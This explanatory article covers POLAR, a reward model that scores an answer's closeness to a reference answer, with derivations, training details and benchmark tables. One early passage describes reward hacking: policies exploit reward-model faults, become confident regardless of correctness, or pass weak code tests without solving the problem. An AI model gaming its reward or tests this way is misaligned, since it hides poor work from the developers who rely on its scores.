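# POLAR and other reward models that score closeness to a reference answer

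## What a reward model does, and what a reference answer adds

A reward model gives a language model's answer a numerical score. Reinforcement learning then changes the language model so that its answers score higher. Most reward models score an answer's quality, which they learn to judge from comparisons that people or other AI systems made between answers. *Pre-Trained Policy Discriminators are General Reward Models* (Dou, Liu and colleagues, 2025) introduced POLAR, a family of reward models that instead score how close an answer comes to an example answer that someone supplies with the question.

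### Policies, answers and scores

A language model writes a text one token (a word or a piece of one) at a time. At each step, it gives every possible next token a probability and draws one according to those probabilities, so it can produce quite different answers to the same prompt. The probability of a whole text is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. Researchers therefore call the model a policy, meaning a rule that gives each possible answer to a prompt a probability. They write it $\pi(\tau \mid x)$, where $x$ is the prompt and $\tau$ (tau) is one complete text that the policy produces, called a trajectory. In a chat, a trajectory is an answer.

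A reward model takes a prompt $x$ and an answer $\tau$ and returns a score, $r(x, \tau)$. Developers often build it from a language model that has been through supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which trains the model to reproduce example answers word by word. They keep the body of the network and attach what *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* (2026) describes as a lightweight reward head, typically a single linear layer. According to the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the head usually takes the network's internal state at the last token as input, so the score comes after the network has processed the entire answer.

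### Learning a score from pairs of answers

The scores have to come from somewhere, and the usual source is a pile of comparisons. An annotator sees one prompt with two answers and picks the better one. A statistical model that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952 connects such choices to scores:

$$P(\tau_A \succ \tau_B \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,\tau_A) - r(x,\tau_B)\big), \qquad \sigma(t) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-t}}$$

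The left side is the probability that an annotator prefers answer A to answer B. The right side depends only on the difference between the two scores, which under this formula is the log-odds that the annotator prefers A.

Suppose a reward model gives one poem 3.0 and another 1.0. The gap of 2 corresponds to predicted odds of $e^2$, or about 7.4 to 1, that an annotator prefers the first poem, which is a probability of 0.88. Training uses the Bradley-Terry loss, $-\log \sigma(r^+ - r^-)$, where $r^+$ is the score of the answer the annotator chose and $r^-$ is the score of the rejected one. If the annotator chose the first poem, the loss is 0.13 and the training step widens the gap slightly. If the annotator chose the second, the loss is 2.13 and the step narrows the gap, with a gradient on the scores about seven times as large.

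Scores of 103 and 101 would have given the same probability, so the scale has no natural zero and a negative score is not necessarily bad. Dou and colleagues nevertheless call this method "absolute preference modeling". "Absolute" refers to the standard of judgement, which the reward model has learned and stored in its weights. The model applies that same standard to any answer, so it needs only the prompt and the answer to produce a score.

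A reward model's score reflects the views of the annotators who labelled its training data. The survey *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) treats the labels as samples from the preferences of a population, in which each annotator may have a different hidden reward function. Training compresses all of these into one score. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* points out that two reasonable annotators may disagree, and that a labeller may reward confidence even when the answer is wrong. Dou and colleagues add that good comparisons are slow and expensive to collect, and that the resulting models often extrapolate poorly to answers unlike those in the training data.

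### Raising the score while staying near the start

Once the reward model exists, reinforcement learning proceeds in a loop. The policy writes answers to a batch of prompts, the reward model scores them, and an update makes the better-scoring answers more probable. Su, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Crossing the Reward Bridge*, set out the simplest version, an algorithm called REINFORCE, which moves the policy's parameters $\theta$ along

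$$\nabla_\theta J = \mathbb{E}\big[\, r(x,\tau)\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(\tau \mid x) \,\big].$$

The update weights each sampled answer by its reward. Su and colleagues first subtract the batch average from every reward and divide by the standard deviation, so answers with above-average rewards become more likely and those with below-average rewards become less likely. Training never shows the policy a better answer, so the policy has to produce one itself, if only by luck, before the update can reinforce it.

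Left alone, this loop follows the score wherever the score leads. Developers therefore subtract a penalty for moving away from the initial policy $\pi_{\text{init}}$, the model as it stood before reinforcement learning:

$$\max_\pi \;\; \mathbb{E}\big[r(x,\tau)\big] - \beta\, D_{\text{KL}}\big(\pi(\tau \mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{init}}(\tau \mid x)\big)$$

$D_{\text{KL}}$ is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another. Here it is the average of $\log \pi(\tau \mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{init}}(\tau \mid x)$ over answers that the new policy generates, and it is zero when the two policies are identical. In the usual implementation, which Lambert describes in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, developers run both models over the same generated text and subtract one log-probability from the other. The penalty is large when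 the new policy often generates text that the initial policy would almost never have produced. According to Lambert, most systems that use reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) still relied on this penalty as of 2026.

The coefficient $\beta$ sets the price of drift, and its effect is easiest to see in the exact solution of the problem:

$$\pi^*(\tau \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\, \pi_{\text{init}}(\tau \mid x)\, \exp\!\left(\frac{r(x,\tau)}{\beta}\right)$$

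$Z(x)$ only makes the probabilities add up to one. Suppose the initial policy was equally likely to write either of the two earlier poems, which scored 3.0 and 1.0. With $\beta = 1$, the best policy writes the first poem 7.4 times as often as the second. With $\beta = 0.5$, the ratio rises to about 55. A very small $\beta$ puts nearly all the probability on the highest-scoring answers, which is desirable only if the scores are reliable enough to justify it.

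Training often raises the reward by exploiting faults in the reward model, while the answers get no better. This is called reward hacking. *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* traces one cause to the construction described above. The body of the network already encodes many features of a text that have nothing to do with quality, and the reward head can learn to reward those that happened to accompany preferred answers in the training data. If annotators tended to favour confident answers, confidence earns reward, and the policy becomes more confident whether or not it is right. Lambert lists the signs of severe over-optimisation: repeated text, sudden switches of language, too many special characters, and mathematical reasoning that is easy to follow but ends in a wildly wrong answer. The KL penalty slows all this down, but it does not distinguish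 exploits from improvements, because it measures only how far the policy has moved from its starting point.

### Where a rule can replace the reward model

For some tasks, a developer can replace the learned score with a fixed program that checks whether a mathematical answer matches the known result or whether code passes its tests. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical book on this kind of training, describes the approach as checking the destination without showing the path. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) extends the list to formal proofs, games with a winner, and factual questions that a database can settle. With a fixed program as the grader, the policy has no flawed reward model to exploit, but it can still cheat by finding code that passes weak tests without solving the problem.

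Rules can check answers to fewer tasks than the examples suggest. *Beyond Verifiable Rewards* (2025) describes long mathematical proofs, where a correct proof is available but is hard to match a new one against. Su and colleagues found that only 60.3% of the mathematical problems in real exams had a single-term numerical answer that a rule could verify. The share fell to 45.4% for questions drawn from many subjects.

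A poem or a piece of everyday advice is even harder to check with a rule. There are thousands of good answers, which may share hardly a phrase, and a rule that separated them from the bad ones would have to include most of what a good editor knows. Dou and colleagues name writing and translation as domains where such rules are too complicated to design in advance. For these tasks, developers have mostly gone back to absolute preference models, which have the weaknesses just described.

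### A reward with three inputs

Unlike an absolute preference model, the mathematical checker has the right answer. Its reward depends on the prompt $x$, a reference answer $\tau^*$, and the policy's candidate answer $\tau$. The simplest such reward is an exact match.

$$r(x, \tau^*, \tau) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if the final answer in } \tau \text{ equals } \tau^* \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

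Reinforcement learning in which the grader has a reference answer for every prompt is called reinforcement fine-tuning (RFT). Like SFT, it uses prompts paired with good answers. SFT raises the probability of the reference answer, token by token, while in RFT the policy generates its own answer and the reference is used only to grade it.

Su and colleagues trained the same 7-billion-parameter model with supervised fine-tuning (SFT) and with reinforcement learning. On school mathematics, the untrained model scored 43.4%. SFT on the reference answers raised that to 45.7%, and reinforcement learning with a rule that checked whether the candidate contained the reference answer raised it to 57.2%. On college-level questions from many subjects, the two methods scored almost the same, 23.1% for SFT and 24.2% for reinforcement learning with the rule. The comparison somewhat favors reinforcement learning,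 because the SFT examples contained no worked reasoning to copy.

In the same experiment, Su and colleagues also tried a graded rule that rewarded a candidate for the share of its words that overlapped with the reference. The model trained with this rule scored 41.7% on mathematics, lower than before any training. Word overlap is a poor measure of agreement because a correct answer can share few words with the reference, and a wrong answer can differ from it by a single digit.

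POLAR learns its measure of closeness. Before it sees any human rankings, the model trains to tell whether two texts came from the same policy, which is why Dou and colleagues call it a policy discriminator. InternLM's *POLAR*, the project's public repository, gives the example of a question about the capital of China with the reference answer "Beijing." The candidate "Beijing." receives a score of −0.57 and the candidate "Shanghai." a score of −11.03. An exact-match rule would have ranked those two just as well. A learned measure is more useful for poems and advice, where no such rule exists but the model can still be given a question, a reference answer and a candidate.

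### Two meanings of "reference policy"

Papers on this subject use the word "reference" for both the starting point of training and its target. In most of the literature, the reference policy is the initial policy, which the KL penalty keeps the trained model close to. Lambert uses the term this way and notes that the reference model is most often the instruction-tuned model that training starts from. *UMM-RM* (2025) uses the phrase "reference SFT policy" and labels the same model "init" in the accompanying formula. Su and colleagues use both senses in one method, with a "reference answer" that an expert wrote and a "reference policy" that is the untrained base model.

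In POLAR, the reference answer stands for a target policy, the one that training should approach. The same training run can also involve an initial policy, which is the model before training. The KL penalty keeps the model close to the initial policy, while the reward moves it towards the target policy, the source of the examples.

### The release of POLAR

POLAR stands for Policy Discriminative Learning. Researchers at Shanghai AI Laboratory and Fudan University released the paper in July 2025, and Dou and colleagues presented it in the main track of NeurIPS 2025. The models have 1.8 billion or 7 billion parameters. InternLM offers each size as a base checkpoint that was pre-trained only to tell policies apart, and as a fine-tuned checkpoint that was also trained on human rankings. The base checkpoints are for developers who want to fine-tune on their own preferences. The code and weights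 are under the Apache 2.0 licence, which permits commercial use and modification.

Dou and colleagues argue that any policy can serve as the target, so the pre-training objective "eliminates reliance on manually defined preferences". An absolute preference model gets its standard from the annotators who made the comparisons. With POLAR, the policy earns reward for coming close to a reference answer, which a person may write or a developer may take from a stronger language model, so it is less clear who has decided what is good.

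## How POLAR is trained and how it scores an answer

POLAR's training has two stages. During pre-training, the network learns to recognise when two texts come from the same policy. A much shorter round of fine-tuning then adjusts its scores to match human rankings. Dou and colleagues motivate the pre-training with a derivation that starts from reinforcement learning under a KL penalty. They conclude that a reward model essentially distinguishes between policies.

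### From the best policy back to the reward

Dou and colleagues take the exact solution for the best policy under a KL penalty, which they credit to a 2023 paper by Rafailov and colleagues, and run it in reverse. Taking logarithms and solving for the reward gives

$$r(x,\tau) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(\tau \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{init}}(\tau \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x).$$

The last term is the same for every answer to a given prompt, so it doesn't affect how the answers rank. The rest is a log ratio, so an answer's reward is higher the more often the best policy writes it relative to the initial policy.

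For example, the initial policy wrote the two poems that scored 3.0 and 1.0 with probability 0.5 each. With $\beta = 1$, the best policy writes the first with probability 0.88 and the second with probability 0.12. The log ratios are $\log(0.88/0.5) = 0.57$ and $\log(0.12/0.5) = -1.43$. They differ by 2.0, as the scores do, and adding $\log Z = 2.43$ to each gives 3.0 and 1.0 again. Anyone who knew both policies could therefore recover the reward, up to a constant, without asking an annotator about either poem.

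A developer who could compute $\pi^*$ would already have the policy they wanted, so the formula is of little direct use. What developers usually have is some of the target policy's answers, for instance ones that an expert wrote. Dou and colleagues move towards that situation by averaging the reward over answers from the best policy. Leaving out the constant, they get

$$\mathbb{E}_{\tau \sim \pi^*}\big[r(x,\tau)\big] \;\sim\; \beta\, \mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}\!\left[\log \frac{\pi^*}{\pi_{\text{init}}}\right] = \beta\, D_{\text{KL}}(\pi^* \,\|\, \pi_{\text{init}}).$$

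For the poems this comes to 0.33. It would be zero if the initial policy were already the best one. Since the average reward turns out to be a distance between two policies, Dou and colleagues propose to train a network that measures such a distance directly. A reference answer $\tau^*$ stands in for the target policy, and an answer $\tau$ that the language model has just written stands in for the policy in training, $\pi_\phi$. The network takes both and returns a number, and the average of that number is their measure of how far apart the policies are:

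$$D(\pi_\phi, \pi^*) = \mathbb{E}_{\tau \sim \pi_\phi,\; \tau^* \sim \pi^*}\big[r_\theta(x, \tau^*, \tau)\big].$$

### Where the derivation is loose

The algebra is exact up to the log ratio. The step from the log ratio to a network that compares two texts is closer to an analogy than a derivation, and it leaves several gaps.

Dou and colleagues present $D$ as a divergence, which should shrink as two policies become more alike, but they train the network to give closer pairs higher scores. This problem is partly one of notation, since $D$ is better understood as a similarity. The KL average has a more serious problem. $D_{\text{KL}}(\pi^* \| \pi_{\text{init}})$ measures how far the initial policy is from the target, and training doesn't change it because both policies are fixed. A reward for closeness has to depend on the policy being trained. Dou and colleagues get such a reward by replacing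 $\pi_{\text{init}}$ with $\pi_\phi$, but they don't justify the substitution.

POLAR learns to decide whether two texts came from the same policy or from different ones, which is an easier problem than computing the ratio. The trained network can't compute the ratio because it never receives the initial policy's probability for each answer. Dou and colleagues used the same POLAR checkpoints to train four different language models. The ratio would have given each model its own reward function, since each had its own starting probabilities.

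POLAR also scores only one answer from each policy, although the distance between two policies depends on all the answers they might give. If a policy replies "yes" to a question 80% of the time and "no" otherwise, two of its own replies will disagree 32% of the time, so a single disagreement is weak evidence that two policies differ. Averaging over many prompts reduces some of this noise, but every prompt in the experiments had only one reference. Dou and colleagues acknowledge that using several references per prompt could reduce the variance of the reward, especially for open-ended tasks.

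The derivation does not guarantee that a policy with a higher POLAR score is closer to its target, so the evidence for that has to come from experiments. POLAR could still work well as a reward model even if its derivation has gaps.

### Pre-training on texts from 184 policies

The pre-training data need no human labels, because whoever generates a text knows which model wrote it. Dou and colleagues take documents from a language-model training corpus and use the first 1 to 1,024 tokens of each as a prompt. They then draw two different language models, called policies, at random from a pool. Policy A continues the prompt twice, which gives the reference and the positive example. Policy B continues it once, which gives the negative example.

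The training loss has the Bradley-Terry form that absolute preference models use:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{pre-train}} = -\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\log \sigma\big(r_\theta(x, \tau_A, \tau_A') - r_\theta(x, \tau_A, \tau_B)\big)\Big]$$

Here $\tau_A$ is the reference, $\tau_A'$ is the second text from policy A, and $\tau_B$ is the text from policy B. An absolute preference model is trained to give the higher score to the answer an annotator picked. During pre-training, POLAR instead learns to give the higher score to $\tau_A'$ because it comes from the same policy as the reference. The loss does not depend on which text is better.

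The pool contains 184 policies. Of these, 53 are base models, which have learned only to continue text, and 53 are chat models. These 106 models come from the Llama, Qwen, Yi, ChatGLM, DeepSeek, Gemma and InternLM families and range from half a billion to 72 billion parameters. The other 78 policies are checkpoints of a single base model, InternLM3-8B, saved at different points in its training. The resulting corpus has 3.6 trillion tokens. The base models and checkpoints generated 3.56 trillion of them, and the chat models generated the remaining 0.04 trillion, or about 1%, by answering a small set of instructions. Although POLAR is used to score answers in a chat, nearly all of its pre-training consists of telling apart continuations of ordinary documents.

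The 78 checkpoints also make up more than half of the policies that wrote those continuations. If each pair of policies is drawn uniformly from the 131 base models and checkpoints, about 35% of the comparisons are between two checkpoints of InternLM3-8B. These checkpoints share an architecture and differ mainly in how long they have trained, so to tell them apart, the network probably has to detect how capable a model is as well as its style. This may help explain why training the network to recognize authorship can also teach it about quality.

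Of the four models that Dou and colleagues later trained with POLAR, three (Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct) were in the pool, and the fourth, InternLM3-8B-Instruct, belongs to the same family as the 78 checkpoints. Dou and colleagues claim that the ability to discriminate generalises to unseen policies. Their reinforcement learning experiments test this claim for references, which were written by models outside the pool, but provide less evidence about candidates from a completely unfamiliar model.

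Some of the models used to generate the corpus fell into loops, repeating the same passage. Dou and colleagues shortened the repetition but left enough to show that the model was prone to looping. This makes sense for a corpus meant to provide clues to authorship rather than examples of good writing, since looping helps to identify a model. They also capped each continuation at 4,096 tokens and trimmed incomplete endings.

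The sampling settings mattered too. Temperature controls how evenly a model spreads its choices over possible next tokens. At low temperatures, texts from different policies were too similar to learn from, and at high temperatures they no longer represented the policies faithfully. Dou and colleagues chose a temperature of 1.0, which leaves the model's probabilities unchanged. At each step, they limited the choice to the 50 most likely tokens (top-k), then to the smallest group of those whose probabilities add up to at least 0.9 (top-p).

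Dou and colleagues built POLAR from existing InternLM2.5 language models, which they pre-trained for one pass over the new data. The smaller POLAR, with 1.8 billion parameters, processed 0.94 trillion tokens on 320 Nvidia H800 chips in 57 hours. The 7-billion-parameter model processed the full 3.6 trillion tokens on 912 chips in 175 hours, or about 160,000 chip-hours. That figure excludes generating the texts, which Dou and colleagues expect to make data for POLAR considerably more expensive than ordinary training data.

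The network's loss measures how well it tells policies apart, and random guessing gives a loss of 0.69. Dou and colleagues trained five smaller versions, with 50 million to 1 billion parameters, and fitted the curve $L = 0.9\,N^{-0.0425}$ to their losses on held-out data, where $N$ is the number of parameters. At 1 billion parameters the curve gives a loss of about 0.37. A network that always gave the correct text a probability of 0.69 would have the same loss, so the discriminator does much better than chance but is far from certain. Some of the remaining error is unavoidable because different policies often write similar texts.

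### What a perfect discriminator would score

The score that a perfect network would produce under POLAR's loss follows from a standard property of pairwise ranking losses. Dou and colleagues do not work out this score, but it describes pre-training more exactly than the derivation from the KL penalty does.

Fix a prompt $x$ and a reference $\tau^*$. Let $p_{\text{same}}(\tau)$ be the probability that the reference's author, asked to continue the prompt again, would write $\tau$. Let $p_{\text{other}}(\tau)$ be the probability that a different policy from the pool would write it. The network receives two texts, $\tau_1$ and $\tau_2$, one from each source. By Bayes' rule, the odds that $\tau_1$ is the one by the reference's author are

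$$\frac{p_{\text{same}}(\tau_1)\; p_{\text{other}}(\tau_2)}{p_{\text{same}}(\tau_2)\; p_{\text{other}}(\tau_1)}.$$

The Bradley-Terry loss treats the difference between two scores as predicted log-odds, and it is lowest when the predictions equal the true log-odds. The logarithm of the expression above splits into a part that depends only on $\tau_1$ and a part that depends only on $\tau_2$. Each part must then be the score of its own text:

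$$r_{\text{ideal}}(x, \tau^*, \tau) = \log \frac{p_{\text{same}}(\tau)}{p_{\text{other}}(\tau)} + c(x, \tau^*)$$

The ideal score is the log of the ratio between the candidate's probability under the model that wrote the reference and its probability under the rest of the pool, plus a constant $c$. This constant can vary with the prompt and reference because the loss only compares candidates that share both.

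The network's input does not identify the policy that wrote the reference, so the network has to infer it from the text. $p_{\text{same}}$ is therefore an average over the policies in the pool, with each policy weighted in proportion to how likely it was to write the reference.

A pool of two policies is small enough to work through by hand. Asked the same question, policy P replies "yes" with probability 0.8 and policy Q with probability 0.2. The reference is "yes". Since P says "yes" four times as often as Q, the reference came from P with probability 0.8. A second reply by the same author is then "yes" with probability

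$$0.8 \times 0.8 + 0.2 \times 0.2 = 0.68,$$

and a reply by the other policy is "yes" with probability $0.8 \times 0.2 + 0.2 \times 0.8 = 0.32$. With the constant set to zero, the candidate "yes" scores $\log(0.68/0.32)$, about +0.75. The candidate "no" scores $\log(0.32/0.68)$, about −0.75.

The formula assumes that, once the reference is fixed, knowing one candidate gives no information about the other. This is not quite true with only two policies, because the one that didn't write the reference must have written the negative example. An exact calculation gives a gap of 1.18 between the two scores instead of 1.51. With a pool of 184 policies, the correction is very small because the set of other policies is almost the same whichever one wrote the reference.

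The ideal score resembles the log ratio that Dou and colleagues derived, but the numerator uses the policy inferred to have written the reference instead of the best policy, and the denominator uses the rest of the pool instead of the initial policy. A candidate therefore scores high if it is more typical of the policy that wrote the reference than of language models in general, regardless of what the policy being trained would have written initially. Answers that nearly every model gives score low.

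If half the policies in a large pool answer "Beijing" 99% of the time when asked for the capital of China, and the other half do so 70% of the time, a reference answer of "Beijing" is only slight evidence that it came from the more reliable half. The ideal score is then about +0.03 for "Beijing" and about −0.18 for any other answer. In InternLM's published example, the scores for "Beijing." and "Shanghai." are more than 10 points apart. An ideal discriminator could produce a larger gap if the policies also differed in their wording, for instance because few of them answer with one word. But InternLM's scores come from the fine-tuned model, and human rankings are a likelier source of such a heavy penalty for a factual error.

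The toy case also shows why the average score is not a true measure of distance, even with unlimited samples. Suppose the target policy P answers "yes" 80% of the time and "no" 20% of the time. Averaged over references from P, the candidate "yes" scores $0.8 \times 0.75 - 0.2 \times 0.75 = 0.45$ and the candidate "no" scores −0.45. A perfect copy of P therefore averages 0.27, while a policy that always answers "yes" averages 0.45. The reward is highest for a policy that always gives the target's most typical answer, though in practice the KL penalty limits how far training goes in that direction.

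### Fine-tuning on 150,000 rankings

A network that only recognises authors would score a faithful imitation equally highly whether the reference was good or bad. Nothing in its training would teach it to penalise a wrong fact more than an unusual phrase. Dou and colleagues therefore add a second stage that uses human rankings to determine which differences count most.

The fine-tuning set has about 150,000 prompts, each with three answers that annotators ranked from best ($\tau_1$) to worst ($\tau_3$). The best answer serves as the reference, and the network learns to score the second-best above the worst:

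$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{fine-tune}} = -\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\log \sigma\big(r_\theta(x, \tau_1, \tau_2) - r_\theta(x, \tau_1, \tau_3)\big)\Big]$$

This loss is the same as in pre-training, except that the second-best answer replaces the text from the same policy as the reference, and the worst answer replaces the text from a different policy. Dou and colleagues justify this by treating the three answers as if they came from policies that meet human standards to different degrees.

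The annotators, company staff with relevant expertise, ranked the answers by preference and by how well they followed the instructions. Nobody asked them which of the two remaining answers was more like the best one. The loss treats the better of these two as the closer one, which is often wrong for open-ended tasks, where a good poem may resemble the reference less than a clumsy imitation does. An absolute preference model that ignored the reference could lower this loss by learning that $\tau_2$ is better than $\tau_3$. The fine-tuned score therefore probably mixes closeness to the reference with general quality, in proportions that the training objective does not fix.

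Dou and colleagues give two accounts of where the three answers came from. In the main text, a single policy generates all three. According to the appendix, most prompts came from UltraFeedback and HH-RLHF, public preference datasets that already have two answers per prompt. The researchers added a third from GPT-4o, OpenAI o1, DeepSeek-R1 or DeepSeek-V3, chosen at random. For a smaller set of real user queries, they generated all three answers with models from the pre-training pool or with those four stronger models.

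The difference affects what the network can learn. If one policy wrote all three answers, the network cannot use authorship to tell the second-best from the worst, and has to rely on whatever the annotators noticed. With mixed sources, the better answer will often come from the better model, so the network can lower the loss partly by recognising answers from more capable models, which is close to what it was trained to do in pre-training. The appendix is more specific about the data, so it probably describes what Dou and colleagues did.

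The appendix also departs from the formula by using the second- and third-ranked answers as the negative pair, which would make the second-best answer the reference in that pair. The file format that InternLM published for fine-tuning confirms the formula, since each record has one reference, one chosen answer and one rejected answer. The model card for the pre-trained checkpoint, *POLAR-7B-Base*, gives the same format for developers who want to supply their own rankings. The sample scores on that card come from the fine-tuned POLAR-7B, so they don't show how the base checkpoint scores answers.

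Fine-tuning takes far less compute than pre-training. It makes one pass over the data in batches of 320, which takes fewer than 500 updates. For the 7-billion-parameter model, this took about half an hour on 16 chips, or about 8 chip-hours, compared with 160,000 for pre-training. Dou and colleagues tried several settings and kept one that avoided over-optimisation.

Dou and colleagues also argue that POLAR needs far fewer human labels than its competitors. They list 15.1 million labelled samples for WorldPM-72B, a reward model from the Qwen group, and 40 million for Skywork-Reward-8B. The first figure is plausible, since WorldPM's developers collected 15 million preference pairs from public forums. The Skywork figure conflicts with another passage in the same appendix, where they say the Skywork models were trained on 80,000 preference pairs. If the smaller number is right, POLAR used almost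 twice as many labelled prompts as Skywork, so it needs fewer labels than some competitors but not all.

### How the network reads three texts

POLAR has the same basic architecture as an absolute preference model but takes a longer input. It reads the prompt, the reference, a separator token, the prompt again, the candidate, and a closing token as one sequence. The reward head computes the score at the closing token.

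Each answer follows its own copy of the prompt, so the network processes roughly twice as much text per score as an absolute preference model would. The network processes this text from left to right. When it reaches the candidate, it can use everything in the reference, for example to check a figure or a name, but it cannot go back and reinterpret the reference in light of the candidate. Swapping the two answers may therefore change the score, even though a true distance would be the same in both directions.

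A single POLAR score is hard to interpret on its own. Both training losses compare candidates for the same prompt and reference, so the zero point can shift when either changes. In InternLM's examples, a word-for-word copy of the reference scores −0.57 on a question about the capital of China and 0.47 on a request for a one-sentence summary of the novel *Dune*. A score of −2 might be excellent for one prompt and mediocre for another, so only scores for the same prompt and reference can be clearly compared.

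### Reinforcement learning with POLAR as the grader

Once POLAR is trained, its weights stay fixed while it grades another model. By contrast, an older method, generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL), usually keeps training its discriminator alongside the policy.

For reinforcement fine-tuning, Dou and colleagues collected 1.25 million prompts, each with one reference answer written by a strong language model. They kept these prompts separate from those in POLAR's own fine-tuning set. They then trained each policy with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a reinforcement learning algorithm that limits how much the policy changes in each update.

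In each round, the policy writes one answer to each prompt in a batch of 1,024, without access to the reference answers. POLAR then scores each answer using the prompt, the reference and the answer itself. A penalty for drifting from the initial policy reduces that score, as in ordinary RLHF.

PPO compares the resulting reward with a prediction from a second network, called the critic, which learns to predict the reward that an answer will earn. The difference between the actual and the predicted reward is, roughly, the advantage, written $\hat{A}$. If the critic predicts −6 for some prompt, an answer that scores −2 has an advantage of +4, and the update makes its tokens more likely. An answer that scores −9 has an advantage of −3, and the update makes its tokens less likely. Although all of these rewards are negative, the update depends only on how they compare with the prediction. The critic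 also largely corrects for POLAR's shifting zero point, because it can learn that some prompts tend to produce lower scores than others.

The policy then takes a step to increase

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\min\big(\rho\,\hat{A},\; \text{clip}(\rho,\, 1-\epsilon,\, 1+\epsilon)\,\hat{A}\big)\Big],$$

where $\rho$ is the new policy's probability for a token divided by the probability under the policy that generated the answer. The clip function keeps the ratio between $1-\epsilon$ and $1+\epsilon$. With a typical $\epsilon$ of 0.2, the update gains nothing more from a good token once its probability has risen by 20%. A single generous score from POLAR can therefore move the policy only a little, although an error that POLAR makes consistently will still add up over many rounds.

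One pass through 1.25 million prompts takes about 1,200 rounds. Dou and colleagues used 32 H800 chips for roughly 48 hours per run, and 64 chips for about 72 hours to train the largest policy, Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct. They set the learning rate to 0.000001 for the policy and 0.00001 for the critic, and mostly kept the recommended values for the other settings in OpenRLHF, the software they used.

InternLM later published a recipe for VERL, another software package for reinforcement learning. POLAR runs on a separate server, and the training program sends it each answer together with the reference, which the recipe stores in a field named "ground_truth". The software treats the reference the same way whether it is a mathematical result or a poem. After training, the policy answers new prompts without a reference or POLAR.

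## The authors' case for measuring difference from a target

Pre-training took almost all of POLAR's computing time and involved no annotators. Dou and colleagues justify this approach by arguing that human comparisons are a poor basis for a general reward model and that telling policies apart is a better one. Their experiments support part of this argument, but the most striking results are due more to the reference answer than to pre-training.

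### Why train on authorship

The argument starts with the cost and inconsistency of human labels. In their NeurIPS slides for *Policy Discriminators are General Reward Models*, Dou, Liu and colleagues (2025) add that annotation has to cover every stage of the policy's training. A policy changes as it learns, so after a thousand updates its answers may look quite different from the ones annotators compared. Collecting new labels at each stage would solve this but multiply the cost.

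Dou and colleagues also object to pre-training a reward model on any single standard, because many criteria have an opposite that reverses the ranking. For example, one user wants a two-line answer and another wants every detail, so a fixed preference for either length serves one of them badly. No list of criteria could cover all such cases, so POLAR is pre-trained without a fixed criterion. The reference answer provides one later, so short candidates should score higher when the reference is two lines long.

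They base this approach on the history of language models. Next-token prediction needs only text and teaches a network abilities that many tasks share. A small amount of labelled data then trains the network to follow instructions. POLAR replaces next-token prediction with telling policies apart, and replaces the instruction data with the 150,000 human rankings. Only computing time limits the supply of pre-training examples, since any language model can generate more.

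The analogy depends on how much the network learns about quality, rather than verbal habits, from recognising authors. To find out, Dou and colleagues trained the same networks with and without pre-training and compared how well each version predicted human rankings and trained a policy.

### Predicting which answer people prefer

The test of human rankings uses RMB, a benchmark of 3,162 questions that several of POLAR's authors helped to build. Each question comes with several ranked answers. POLAR receives the top-ranked answer as the reference and has to score the second-ranked answer above the third, so guessing would be right 50% of the time. Dou and colleagues added a private set of real user queries, of unstated size, and removed any overlap with the training data.

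They compared POLAR with five absolute preference models, and scored each of the five with and without the reference in the prompt. The table below shows the results for two of them, Skywork-Reward-27B and InternLM2-Reward-20B, in per cent. The last row is a simple mean of the twelve categories.

| Category | POLAR-1.8B | POLAR-7B | Skywork-27B, no reference | Skywork-27B, with reference | InternLM2-20B, no reference | InternLM2-20B, with reference |
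|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmlessness | 74.2 | 77.7 | 75.9 | 76.1 | 66.8 | 64.8 |
| NLP tasks | 68.5 | 71.3 | 71.3 | 61.9 | 70.6 | 67.8 |
| Multilingual | 80.8 | 80.0 | 76.9 | 60.0 | 69.2 | 64.0 |
| Chat | 75.1 | 79.1 | 72.3 | 67.2 | 69.5 | 62.1 |
| Brainstorming | 74.8 | 72.3 | 73.6 | 68.6 | 74.8 | 72.3 |
| Role playing | 70.6 | 67.7 | 70.6 | 69.1 | 75.0 | 67.7 |
| STEM | 79.8 | 81.0 | 54.8 | 52.4 | 52.4 | 60.7 |
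| Instruction following | 73.1 | 65.4 | 69.2 | 73.1 | 65.4 | 69.2 |
| Closed and open QA | 80.3 | 80.3 | 62.0 | 56.3 | 56.3 | 52.1 |
| Creative writing | 85.5 | 85.5 | 56.6 | 60.5 | 51.3 | 60.5 |
| Coding | 65.8 | 68.4 | 60.5 | 68.4 | 63.2 | 54.0 |
| Reasoning | 69.2 | 69.2 | 53.9 | 46.2 | 53.9 | 46.2 |
| Published average | 74.0 | 76.3 | 72.4 | 70.6 | 66.7 | 64.5 |
| Simple mean | 74.8 | 74.8 | 66.5 | 63.3 | 64.0 | 61.8 |

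POLAR-1.8B leads Skywork-27B by 1.6 points on the published averages, and by 8.3 points if every category is weighted equally. Dou and colleagues do not state their weighting, but their figures are consistent with counting every question equally, with harmlessness making up a little over half of the questions. Skywork-27B does slightly better than POLAR-1.8B on harmlessness, so the size of POLAR-1.8B's lead depends largely on how much weight that category gets.

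Equal weights also have a drawback, because the reasoning category seems to be small. Its scores in the table are all multiples of one thirteenth, which suggests that it has about 13 questions and that a single question moves the score by almost 8 points. The same calculation gives about 84 questions for STEM and about 76 for creative writing, enough that a 20-point lead is unlikely to be luck.

Dou and colleagues report that POLAR-7B leads by 26.2 points on STEM, measured against Skywork-27B without a reference. InternLM2-20B scored higher than that Skywork-27B baseline when it had the reference, and POLAR-7B leads it by 20.3 points. In creative writing, the lead likewise falls from the 27.6 points in the abstract to 25.0.

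Adding a reference to the prompt lowered the overall scores of both rival models, but neither had been trained to use one. The prompt called the reference a "desired output" and asked the assistant for "your own unique response", so a candidate close to the reference could look like a failure to follow the instructions.

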